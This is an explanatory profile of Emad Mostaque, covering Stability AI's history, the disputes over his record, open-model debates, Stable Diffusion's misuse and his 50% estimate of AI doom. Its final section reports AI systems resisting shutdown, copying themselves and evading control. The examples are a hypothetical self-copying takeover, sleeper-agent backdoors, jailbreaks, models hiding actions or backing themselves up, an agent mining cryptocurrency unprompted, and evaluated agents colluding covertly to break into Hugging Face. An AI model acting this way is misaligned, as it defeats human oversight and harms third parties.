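# Emad Mostaque on open-source AI, existential risk and the post-labor economy

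## Mostaque's career and the disputes over his record

Emad Mostaque is a British-Bangladeshi entrepreneur who founded Stability AI, the London company that in August 2022 let anyone download the image generator Stable Diffusion. He resigned in March 2024 and now runs Intelligent Internet, which builds AI for public use. He believes three things that people seldom believe together: that powerful AI should be open and widely owned, that it has about an even chance of wiping out humanity, and that it will soon make most human thinking work economically worthless. Supporters of open AI usually think the danger is small, and people who share his estimate of the risk usually want fewer people to control the technology.

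A model has *open weights* if anyone can download and run its trained parameters, the numbers that make up the finished system, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. It is *open source*, as the term is used here, if the developer has released the data and code too, though Mostaque often uses the term for open weights alone. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every task. A person's *p(doom)* is the probability they assign to AI wiping out humanity or doing comparable harm.

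Mostaque went from Oxford into hedge funds and also worked on cryptocurrency projects, as Metz and Bergen (2024) report in *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Liron Shapira, *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, he said that about fifteen years earlier he had built an AI team to look for existing drugs that might help with autism. He thought the same approach would suit COVID-19, and in 2020 he launched CAIAC (Collective and Augmented Intelligence Against COVID-19) to organise with AI what researchers already knew about the disease. AI labs promised him the use of their models, but he says almost none delivered, some for safety reasons and some for commercial ones. He decided that such models needed an open equivalent, which led him to found Stability AI.

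VentureBeat gives 2020 as the company's founding year, but Metz and Bergen give 2019, before the pandemic. If they are right, the broken promises can't explain why the company was founded, though they could explain why it turned to open models.

### Who made Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. In training, a program adds random noise to a picture until nothing recognisable remains, and the model learns to reverse the process, guided by a caption. Given pure noise and a new caption, it can then produce a new picture. Björn Ommer's research group, first at Heidelberg and then at LMU Munich, found a way to do this on a compressed version of the image instead of on every pixel, which takes far less computing. Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann, Dominik Lorenz, Patrick Esser and Ommer wrote the paper on this method, called "latent diffusion".

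More people and organizations helped turn that method into Stable Diffusion. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Rombach led the work with Esser, who by then was at the video startup Runway. LAION, a volunteer group that compiles public datasets, supplied the training images, a subset that a second model had selected for beauty. Stability supplied a cluster of 4,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which ran for about a month, and its developer Katherine Crowson contributed some ideas. The resulting model needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it ran on a good home computer.

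The Munich side describes the division of labour in much the same way. LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022) credits the algorithm to Ommer's group and says the training took place on Stability's servers. In the notes to the original code, which Ecosyste.ms' *Stable Diffusion* reproduces, the researchers thank Stability for a "generous compute donation". Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) records that Stability then released the code and weights publicly on August 22, 2022, under the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence. Since the training images came from a public collection, the release came close to being fully open source.

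Stability gave computing to other groups too. Mostaque told Shapira that it was at one point probably the third-largest donor of computing in the United States, though this ranking is his own estimate. He named as recipients OpenFold, a project that builds open software for predicting the shapes of proteins; the startup Liquid AI; and two communities that he says Stability helped get started, LAION and EleutherAI, a group of researchers who train and publish open language models. He says these groups produced "datasets, models and more". The best-documented grant is the one that produced Stable Diffusion. Another project was cancelled after receiving at least €2.22 million of computing in four months, according to an outside researcher's estimate cited by Fudzilla, a technology site relaying an earlier report.

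*Inside the $1 billion love affair* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) reconstructs the deal from 20 interviews and hundreds of pages of documents. About ten days after the test version appeared, an employee of Coatue, a New York hedge fund, emailed Mostaque to introduce himself. Within another ten days, Mostaque told a confidant that he had a term sheet. Coatue agreed to invest $50 million at a valuation of $500 million, and the venture firm Lightspeed joined. When the deal closed on September 19, Stability had raised $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Smaller investors had valued it at $100 million weeks before.

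### The Forbes investigation

In June 2023 Forbes published an investigation, based on interviews with more than 30 people, that accused Mostaque of exaggerating his own record and his company's. He answered in a blog post. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) lists the charges alongside his answers, and the table is based on it.

| Subject | What Forbes reported | What Mostaque replied |
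|---|---|---|
| Oxford degrees | He claimed a bachelor's and a master's. He had no master's and was applying for the "Oxford MA", which the university grants to its alumni without further coursework. | He never attended his graduation ceremony, so he "technically" had neither degree. He had paid £60 to receive both by post. |
| CAIAC and its partners | He listed UNESCO, the OECD, the World Health Organization and the World Bank as partners when pitching to investors. Three had no record of a partnership. UNESCO knew only of an early COVID-19 data initiative. | PetaPixel found no answer to this in his post. |
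| Credit for Stable Diffusion | His press releases left out the model's origins. Ommer said that Stability "jumped on this wagon only later on". | Stability had repeatedly and publicly called itself a collaborator, alongside the LMU group and Runway. |
| Amazon | He spoke of an 80 percent discount on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. A Stability spokesperson said there was no special deal. Three former employees said AWS threatened to cut the company off over millions in unpaid bills. | Stability had a "strategic business alliance" with Amazon, which built it a rare dedicated cluster. The company had settled some "payment timing issues" by August. |
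| Midjourney, a rival image generator | His pitch decks said that Stability "co-created" it. Its founder, David Holz, said Mostaque made a "very small" donation and nothing more. | The two had discussed creating products jointly, and the decks always listed Midjourney as an independent organization. |

The charge about international partners is the most damaging, because the organisations contradicted him and had no quarrel with him. The charge about Midjourney is similar. Holz was a competitor, but Mostaque's own reply describes talks about a joint project, which do not amount to co-creation. The charge about his degrees is minor, and he concedes the facts.

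Mostaque did not conceal who made Stable Diffusion, and the written record on this is more favorable to him than Forbes was. Stability named Esser and Rombach as the project's leaders in its first announcement, ten months before the Forbes investigation. In November 2022 Mostaque posted that the model "came from" the Munich group, and Ommer Lab's *Stable Diffusion in the Press* still displays the post. Individual press releases may well have left the scientists out, and Ommer has reason to resent that the public came to associate the model with the company that had the large press department.

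The evidence on the Amazon dispute is mixed. Amazon's *Stability AI selects AWS as its preferred cloud provider* (2022) confirms a business relationship but not an 80 percent discount. Mostaque admits to late payments, but the alleged threat to cut off access rests on the word of former staff. Another former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that the backlog lasted until Coatue and Lightspeed stepped in.

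Much of the rest of his reputation comes from people who worked for him, usually unnamed. They described a company with no structure and priorities that changed from day to day. Several told Bloomberg that he claimed to have been a secret agent for the British government. When Metz and Bergen asked him about his resignation, he joked that he had gone back to being one. He responded to the complaints about management by saying that a defined business strategy would have been "weird" at so early a stage, and that he had chosen some leaders badly.

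Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder, alleged in a July 2023 lawsuit that Mostaque had deceived him into selling a 15 percent stake for $100, months before the big funding round. Mostaque and the company disputed this. *Stability AI cofounder sold stake now worth over $500 million for $100* (Mollman, 2023) uses a valuation well above any that investors had paid. At a valuation of $1 billion, a 15 percent stake is worth $150 million.

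### Money, investors and the resignation

By the autumn of 2023 Stability was running out of cash. *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* (Bergen and Metz, 2023) cites two people who said the company was spending roughly $8 million a month on bills and payroll. Mostaque posted, and later deleted, revenue figures of $1.2 million for August and an expected $3 million for November.

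An internal forecast from October, which Forbes saw, was much worse. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil* gives its main figures as $11 million in income and $153 million in expenses, with less than $4 million left in the bank. Computing made up $99 million of the expenses, or over $8 million a month, which is as much as Bergen and Metz's sources gave for the company's total monthly spending.

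Unpaid bills may explain the difference. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Stability AI defaulted on payments to AWS, owed Google Cloud and CoreWeave*, the company had underpaid Amazon by $1 million for July and did not plan to pay the $7 million due for August on time. It also owed $1 million to Google and $600,000 to CoreWeave, another cloud provider. These figures come from leaked projections rather than audited accounts. Reports also differ on how much the chipmaker Intel invested that October. Bergen and Metz say just under $50 million, while Forbes later found that only $20 million had arrived.

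The 2024 forecast is the most awkward one for an advocate of open models, because Stability expected about 98 percent of its revenue, $139 million, to come from reselling computing that it rented from others. A former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that for a long time the company gave its models away and looked for revenue elsewhere. According to the forecast, it had still not found much. Mostaque responds that the company was two years old and that OpenAI had "7 years and over a billion to build, plus Microsoft". He accepts that Stability began to focus on revenue only in late 2023.

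The investors had lost patience well before that. In January 2023 Sri Viswanath, the Coatue partner on Stability's board, told the company that it should find a new chief executive, according to one of Mathews and Garfinkle's sources. Stability tried and failed to raise money at a reported valuation of about $4 billion. Lightspeed complained that recent figures did not match what Stability had told it before, according to documents Mathews and Garfinkle saw. In October Coatue gave up its board seat, which one source attributed to a conflict of interest over Intel's investment. On October 24 it wrote to demand that Mostaque step down and that the company seek a buyer. People familiar with the talks told Bergen and Metz that Stability approached at least two possible buyers, but its spokesperson denied that it was for sale.

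Staff were leaving too. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that the vice presidents of product, engineering, research and applied machine learning all left within a year, as did the former chief researcher David Ha. Ed Newton-Rex, who ran the audio team, resigned in November 2023 because he rejected the company's view that training on copyrighted work is fair use; the programmer Simon Willison reproduces his statement. Rombach, Blattmann and Lorenz, who wrote the latent diffusion paper with two others, left in March 2024.

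Days later Mostaque resigned as chief executive and as a director. Stability AI said he was leaving "to pursue decentralized AI", meaning AI whose models, computers and governance are spread among many parties. He wrote on X that concentrated power in AI is bad for everyone, that he was stepping down to fix this "at Stability & elsewhere", and that the decision was his own, since his shares gave him a majority of the votes. The Decoder's *Stability AI CEO Emad Mostaque steps down to focus on decentralized AI* reports that he also thought those shares gave him too much power over the company. Metz and Bergen attribute his departure to quarrels with investors and waves of resignations, while Forbes attributes it to backers who united against him.

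Both accounts can be true. Mostaque held a majority of the votes, so nobody could fire him, and nobody did. But voting control did not help the company pay for cloud computing, and by March 2024 he had lost his main investors' support and most of the scientists behind his best-known product. He has also given more reasons for leaving over time. He told Mathews and Garfinkle that there are better chief executives than him for scaling a business. Two years later he told Shapira that he had seen image generation becoming a commodity, and that he left when he came to think the chance of doom was 50%. He has also spoken of a "paid campaign" against him, and VentureBeat reported at the time that he meant to give details later.

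Stability has since survived as a narrower business that makes tools for music, games and entertainment. It raised about $80 million and appointed a new chief executive in June 2024, according to Reuters' *Cash-strapped Stability AI raises $80 million with new CEO and board* (2024). In August 2026 it raised another $76 million from investors including the three largest record companies, though Dina (2026), in *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model*, notes that Stability disclosed no valuation and still faces copyright cases. Coatue invested in both rounds, and Stability AI (2026) announced that a Coatue co-founder had joined its board, which suggests that the fund's quarrel was more with Mostaque than with the company.

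These disputes have little bearing on whether his arguments about AI are sound. His p(doom) of 50 percent is no better or worse supported because he collected his degree late. They matter more for his factual claims, some of which are easier for others to confirm. Anyone can download what he says he has released. His numbers need more care. He told Shapira that Stability's models had about 300 million downloads, while the company's own figure in the week he left was "over 150 million", though the two may not count the same thing. His statements about partners and future deals are the least reliable. Stability once promised to build AI models for nation-states and, as Data Center Dynamics reports, failed to do so. In 2026 Mostaque told Shapira that "dozens of nations" were already lined up for Intelligent Internet's policy software. After the episode with UNESCO and the World Bank, it is reasonable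 to wait for the nations to confirm this.

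## The case for open models and against concentrated control

Little of Mostaque's case for open AI depends on his word, so a reader who distrusts his account of his own career can still judge it. He has made four arguments at different times, and they do not all require the same kind of openness.

### Why he wants AI to be open

Mostaque's oldest argument for open models is about power. In October 2022 he told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that he trusted people and communities more than a "centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". OpenAI gave him an example a year later. Its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, with little explanation. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Mostaque criticised OpenAI during the crisis. Whoever was right, a few directors, employees and investors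 had decided who would run the leading AI company, and nobody outside that group had a say.

When he resigned from Stability four months later, he wrote that he was "not going to beat centralized AI with more centralized AI". A second company built like OpenAI would put another small group in charge, even if it gave its models away. He saw his own majority of votes as part of the problem, and The Decoder quotes his call for "more transparent and distributed governance". People who download an open model can keep it permanently, but they have no say in whether another will be made, and Stable Diffusion's users still depended on whoever would pay for the next cluster of chips.

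His second argument is that outsiders can inspect open systems. He made it in December 2024 on Nathan Labenz's podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*. He criticised closed models and also "open weight closed data models", naming two of the most downloaded families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. He cited Anthropic's "sleeper agents" research, in which the company trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared, then found that standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Because nobody can read a model's weights as a programmer reads code, this argument supports releasing the training data much more than it supports releasing weights alone.

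The third argument is for *sovereign AI*, which a country, community or person controls and runs without depending on a foreign or private provider. Mostaque's example is a Mexican health model, built on a shared base and then trained on Mexico's own medical textbooks. In 2026 he also made a political case for sovereign AI, telling Shapira that if governments are going to take advice from AI on tax and policy, citizens should be able to check whether it serves them.

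He is less clear about who would control the shared base. He told Labenz that the world needs only one health model that everybody can adapt, not a million, and that a central organisation should keep the common knowledge on cancer, climate and education. That organisation would have a good deal of power, and a single gold standard could easily erase differences that local models are supposed to protect. For example, he asked why the world has so many different vaccine schedules when "people are people", but countries vaccinate differently partly because they have different diseases and budgets.

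Finally, he thinks schools and clinics need AI that they can run themselves. He estimated in the same interview that a device that could run a model as capable as the original GPT-4 offline would cost about $50 and draw around five watts. He wants no "black boxes" in medicine, teaching or government, and he would choose a model that behaves predictably over the most capable one. This is his most practical argument, and it would hold even if OpenAI were perfectly governed. A clinic with its own copy can keep patient records in the building, and it does not have to retest everything whenever a supplier changes the model.

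### What happened to Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion was the first big test of these ideas, and it went badly in one way that critics had predicted. The original code included a safety filter, which compared each finished picture with a list of forbidden concepts and returned a black image if it found a match. A hosted service runs this check on the company's machines, where users can't remove it, but anyone running the model on a home computer could delete the few lines of code that did the check. Javier Rando and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, also found that the filter checked only for sexual content and ignored violence.

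A developer can instead try to build the restriction into the model. But, as the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) notes, expert users can change the code and continue the training with their own data, which can restore what the developer took out. A company can close an account on its own service, but it cannot delete a released model from other people's computers.

The collaborators knew before the launch that the open model could be misused. The High Court judgment reproduces a chat from August 8, 2022, in which Apolinário Passos, apparently an engineer at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, imagined someone taking the model "without safety safeguards" and generating "horrible things". He was mostly concerned about the brand, and suggested giving the downloadable model a different name from Stability's service. Two weeks later the weights came out under the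 same name. That autumn, Mostaque told the Verge that people were responsible for using the technology ethically and legally, and that he expected only a very small share of uses to be bad.

Even if only a small share of uses are harmful, they can add up to a lot of harm. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt counted almost 35,000 downloadable add-ons for making images of identifiable people. Most worked with Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open model by some of the same researchers. Users had downloaded the add-ons nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96 percent of the add-ons depicted women. Making an add-on takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a home computer. Many were meant for sexual images, although the sites that hosted them generally banned such use. The download count doesn't measure how many images people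 made or how many victims there were.

#### The dispute over version 1.5

Stability tried to slow down in the autumn of 2022 by holding back version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion. Its chief information officer, Daniel Jeffries, explained that regulators and the public had asked for more care about illegal and harmful uses. Runway, the startup where Patrick Esser worked, published the weights anyway on October 20. Stability asked Hugging Face to take them down as leaked intellectual property. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that Esser and Robin Rombach had created the model and thanked Stability for donating the computing power. Stability then withdrew its request.

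A company that argued against central control tried to use ownership to delay a model's release for safety reasons, and failed because control was shared. In August 2024 Runway removed the model from its Hugging Face page, but other people had copies and uploaded them again.

#### The abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, the collection behind every version of Stable Diffusion that the London court examined, holds 5.85 billion links to images with their captions, but not the images themselves. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). He started with the entries that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe. He checked their links with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that recognises known abuse images by their digital fingerprints,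 and then looked for entries that closely resembled the matches. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the results, so Thiel did not have to view or keep the images.

He found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside checks confirmed 1,008. That is about one suspected entry in 1.8 million, and probably an undercount, since many links were dead and he searched only part of the collection. Thiel thought the images had probably influenced the models somewhat, but a model that has learned about children and about sexual activity separately can combine the two without seeing an example. He recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked added safeguards. LAION took the dataset offline and in August 2024 published a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed.

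The finding supports Mostaque's argument about inspection, since Thiel could search the collection only because LAION had published it. Nobody outside OpenAI or Midjourney could search those companies' collections. But the finding also shows the limits of inspection after release, because the search came 16 months after Stable Diffusion came out, when the models were already on a great many computers.

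#### Stability's response

Stability answered that it had trained its models on a filtered part of LAION-5B, that it hosted only versions with safeguards, and that it had not released version 1.5. It had taken its most serious measure a year before Thiel's study. For version 2.0, released on November 24, 2022, the company retrained the model from scratch, leaving out any picture that LAION's detector rated more than 10 percent likely to be unsafe. Mostaque explained on the chat platform Discord that an open model cannot contain both children and sexual content, for the same reason that Thiel later gave.

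Many users hated it. The strict filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people, so version 2.0 was worse at drawing them. In December Stability released version 2.1, trained further with a much looser cut-off of 98 percent. Version 1.5 remained popular, and nobody had to upgrade.

Stability also became less open about its data while Mostaque was still in charge. According to the High Court, the documentation for the Stable Diffusion XL models of 2023 no longer described how the company had trained them, and it dropped the earlier warnings about sexual and violent material in the training set. Stability never published the weights of version 1.6, from November 2023.

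The problem has since grown. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It had reported in 2023 that offenders favoured open models, particularly Stable Diffusion, because they could run them offline without any checks. Closed services also cause harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026. xAI restricted the feature after governments and the public objected, but no one can restrict Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the same way.

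### Artists, training data and the courts

Mostaque thinks AI developers should be free to learn from anything they can lawfully see. He told Labenz that a copyright exemption like the one Singapore had and Britain was then considering "kinda makes sense", since nobody would expect a household robot to cover its ears when a Taylor Swift song came on. In December 2022 Stability agreed to honour artists' opt-outs, collected by the startup Spawning, for its third model, and these soon covered about 80 million images. Artists objected that they should not have to ask to be left out. Mostaque's robot comparison also doesn't address the commercial complaint that the finished system's pictures compete for sales with those of the people whose work trained it.

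He added, wrongly, that Stability "didn't use any" images from Getty, the stock photography company suing it. Stability accepted in the High Court that its training had used at least some images from Getty's websites, and that its models could produce pictures with Getty's watermark.

Getty narrowed its British case against Stability over time. Copyright law could apply when a developer copies pictures to train on them, or when it distributes a model that is itself an illegal copy. Getty dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its claim about the pictures that users generated, after Stability blocked the prompts in question. On November 4, 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the rest of the copyright case. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that she decided the model was not an infringing copy because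 its weights had never stored Getty's pictures.

Getty did win a limited trademark ruling over the watermarks. Stability argued that only the users were responsible for them, a position similar to Mostaque's 2022 comments about misuse, but the judge rejected that argument (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that she then let Getty appeal on copyright but refused Stability permission to appeal on trademarks. Getty was to bring its appeal in 2026, according to *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Even if Getty wins, British courts will not have decided whether the training itself was lawful.

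The American cases could decide that, but they are slow. Getty sued in Delaware in February 2023 and sued again in California in August 2025. It alleges that Stability copied more than 12 million photographs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) let the trademark and unfair competition claims continue. It dismissed the claim that Stability had knowingly provided false copyright information to hide infringement, but allowed Getty to rewrite it. The main copyright claim also goes ahead, though the court did not rule on it because Stability had not asked for its dismissal.

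In Andersen v. Stability AI, a group of artists is suing Stability, Midjourney, Runway and the art site DeviantArt. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of their claims in October 2023, as Managing IP's *AI platforms score early win in copyright class action* reports, but the artists rewrote them. In August 2024 he let the central copyright claims proceed, in an order that IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) calls mixed. Mostaque had helped the artists by boasting that Stable Diffusion compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them, a remark Orrick cited. It described the technology badly, and the London court later found more or less the opposite.

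Judge Orrick will hear arguments on September 29, 2027 about whether the artists can sue as a class and whether he can decide the case without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). He has set no trial date. The car photography company Evox has brought another suit, over at least 100,000 pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. Nearly four years after the first complaints, none of these courts has ruled on whether training Stable Diffusion was lawful. This uncertainty is a particular problem for open data, because a developer who publishes a training set also shows potential plaintiffs what is in it.

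### Does curated data make AI safer and better?

Mostaque's answer to most of these problems is better data. "You are what you eat", he told Labenz. In his view, the data matters more than the model's design, because different designs perform about equally on the same data. He thinks a medical model should need no more than a doctor learns between kindergarten and medical school, and that developers who don't want a model to have information about biological weapons should leave it out of the training set.

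Good evidence supports a version of this. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats. The models did about as well as others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to retrain them on the removed material for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments). This gives far more protection than a removable filter, and it is built into the weights.

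Filtering still leaves gaps. Labenz worried that models might work out the missing knowledge. Mostaque added that a user might supply it in the prompt, though he doubted that many would and called this "relatively controllable". *Deep Ignorance* confirms that filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt. Mostaque also expects models that can read millions of words at once to be able to figure out "just about anything", and he said an agent loose on the internet was a different case.

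Curated data can also make small models better. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Microsoft researchers trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on selected code and synthetic textbooks, and it solved about half the problems on a standard programming test. But some of the quality of open models comes from closed ones. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written the textbooks, and Labenz said a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, a well-funded open developer, had told him that the institute could not do its final stage of training without examples from GPT-4 or a similar model.

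#### A seven-billion-parameter doctor

In spring 2026 Mostaque said that a model of seven billion parameters had "outperformed GPT-5 and all human doctors". The closest match among Intelligent Internet's published models is II-Medical-8B, which has eight billion parameters and came out in May 2025. According to the model card published with it, II-Medical-8B scored 40 percent on HealthBench; the card compares this result with those of OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4.5. A version released the following month scored about 47 percent. GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, scored 67 percent.

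HealthBench is a sensible test for the comparison. OpenAI built it from 5,000 realistic health conversations, and 262 physicians helped write the criteria that another AI model uses to grade the answers. A score of 47% is impressive for a model that runs on a laptop. It supports Mostaque's view that small, specialised models can be good enough to be useful, but it does not show that one beat GPT-5. If he had a newer model in mind, he would need to show its scores on the same test.

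There is a little more evidence for the comparison with doctors. When OpenAI asked physicians to write HealthBench answers without AI, the physicians scored below the leading models. But they were replying to typed questions, which is a small part of a doctor's work, and no benchmark has compared any model with all human doctors. According to its model card, II-Medical-8B is not suitable for medical use.

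The model is also not a clean test of curated data. Intelligent Internet published the medical examples it used, but it added them to Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already trained on a vast dataset it has not released. Five months earlier, Mostaque had said of the Qwen models that "no one's got any idea what's inside".

### What he would regulate

In May 2023 Stability sent the US Senate a paper for its hearing on AI oversight, with a letter from Mostaque. He argued that open models and datasets would improve safety through transparency, keep the market competitive and help the United States stay ahead. He also supported some restraint, and two months earlier had signed a call for a pause in AI training. In September Stability joined the White House's voluntary commitments, which include testing models for security risks before release. It attended the British government's AI Safety Summit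 at Bletchley Park that November, but was not among the ten companies that took part in the session on government testing of advanced models.

By December 2024 he had given up on most forms of regulation. He told Labenz that it was too late for a pause, and that neither liability rules nor limits on computing would last, because no country could risk falling behind. He still wanted anyone who uses AI to make decisions in a regulated industry, such as health care, to have to disclose the AI's training data. He also wanted governments to regulate AI speech "heavily", arguing that a model that can copy a loved one's voice could manipulate almost anybody. He said that Stability had built such a model and withheld it because it was dangerous. He also accepted that regulators might restrict access to the most capable systems.

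He therefore does not believe that developers should release everything, and he acted on this with the speech model. But he has not given a test for when a model is too dangerous to release, and Stability applied different standards to voices and to images. His disclosure rule is clearer and would be demanding. A clinic that used II-Medical-8B to make decisions would break it, because the model is built on Qwen3, and nobody outside Alibaba can say what data Qwen3 was trained on.

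## A 50% chance of doom and the question of open release

Mostaque has said publicly since March 2023 that AI is dangerous, which makes his lack of a test for dangerous releases matter more. His warnings have since become starker, and he has largely given up hope that anyone will stop the technology.

### From the pause letter to the coin toss

He first warned of the danger by signing the *pause letter*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published that month. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules. Mostaque said at the time that companies should put commercial priorities aside. Stability was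 not training anything close to GPT-4, so a pause would have done his own company little harm and might have helped it catch up.

He has since emphasized this signature. In spring 2026 he told Shapira that he thought he was the only AI chief executive who had signed, apart from Elon Musk, who did not yet run an AI company. By summer he had dropped the exception for Musk. Neither version is right. Fortune (2023) named Connor Leahy, head of the AI lab Conjecture, as another signatory. *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (Losey, 2023) reproduces part of the list of signatories, which also includes the chief executives of Unanimous AI, Central Casting AI and Kognic. These were small companies, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign. Mostaque could fairly say that his company was the best-known AI developer whose chief executive signed.

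Two months later he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed too. This statement was easier for them to sign because it does not call for anyone to stop anything.

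Mostaque's 50% estimate dates from 2024, when he wrote that the chance of systems more capable than humans wiping everyone out over "an undefined time period" is "a coin toss, especially given the approach we are taking right now". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book by the AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reproduces the statement. He repeated the figure to Shapira in the spring of 2026 and again that summer in *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*, a debate on the physicist Brian Keating's podcast, Into the Impossible. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who argues that people will not be able to control superintelligence.

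### What the 50% means

Mostaque did not derive the number from a model. When Keating complained that p(doom) is poorly defined and comes without error analysis, Mostaque agreed that there is "no real way to quantify these things". He called the number a "conversation starter" and a shorthand for how worried he is.

He came closer to giving a reason when he told Shapira that the outcomes are "very binary", with AI either destroying humanity or solving most of the world's problems. But two possible outcomes need not be equally likely, any more than a lottery ticket has an even chance of winning. His 50% shows that he is very worried and would not be surprised either way, but nothing in his reasoning favours it over 35% or 65%.

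Other people's estimates are hard to compare with Mostaque's because they are often about different events. In the table, Amodei's figure comes from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and Yampolskiy's from The Strategist's *Debating AI armageddon at The Sydney Dialogue* (2025). The rest come from If Anyone Builds It.

| Person | Estimate | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
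| Emad Mostaque | 50% | AI wipes everyone out, with no time limit |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute | 20% | Most humans die within 10 years of the arrival of AI that makes human labour obsolete |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same 10 years |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | About 20% | AI kills her before 2100 |
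| Roman Yampolskiy | Close to 100% | AI destroys humanity |

*If Anyone Builds It* also objects to giving a single figure. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it could but won't. Mostaque's number seems to mix the two. He calls the technical problem "really, really hard", but he also thinks governments will refuse to do things that would help.

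### How he thinks it would happen

In his main scenario, developers build a very capable system for some ordinary purpose, and in training it picks up a tendency to keep itself running. It copies itself onto other machines so that nobody can switch it off. It then works out that only humans could shut it down or build a rival, so it kills them, even if it doesn't hate them, and turns off the other AIs.

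Mostaque thinks a system would only have to be very competent and very persuasive to do this, and that today's models are nearly there. He told Shapira that he is sure an AI could wipe out humanity but unsure whether one will.

He blames the way developers train models. He compares this training to a school where AI learns skills, and says AI never had a home in which to learn right from wrong. He is exaggerating when he says that most models learn "no values whatsoever", since the large developers all train theirs to refuse harmful requests. He argues more carefully that this training is superficial and leaves many other personalities underneath. As evidence he cites Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous person who gets new models to drop their restrictions within hours of release. Mostaque says he might lower his estimate if a model came out that Pliny couldn't break.

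Jailbreaks of this kind are good evidence that safety training is shallow, but weaker evidence for his scenario, in which the AI acts without any user asking it to. They are also hard to reconcile with his support for open release, since people can remove the restrictions from an open model without Pliny's skills.

As examples of AI acting on its own initiative, Mostaque cites developers' safety reports in which models hide what they are doing or try to back themselves up. He also told Shapira that an Alibaba model had diverted computing power during training to mine cryptocurrency "so it could persist itself", though he said he didn't know if this was true. Alibaba researchers did report that an agent had mined cryptocurrency without being told to, but they described this as a side effect of training. Mostaque added the survival motive, and the behavior is worrying even without it.

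Mostaque now worries most about swarms, large groups of agents that work together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. This is Mostaque's best evidence, because the agents organised themselves without permission. However, their main motive seems to have been to find out how OpenAI was scoring them, rather than to outlive their creators.

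When Keating asked what would lower his p(doom), Mostaque said he would like to see models become more ethical as they grow more capable and, when left alone, more "zen". He thinks roughly the reverse has happened over the last year. Yampolskiy doesn't think such behaviour would be strong evidence of safety, because a system that is friendly today can learn, improve itself and turn on people later. He wants somebody to publish a method for controlling superintelligence that keeps working as the system becomes more capable, and he says no company even claims to have one.

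### Would limits on computing work?

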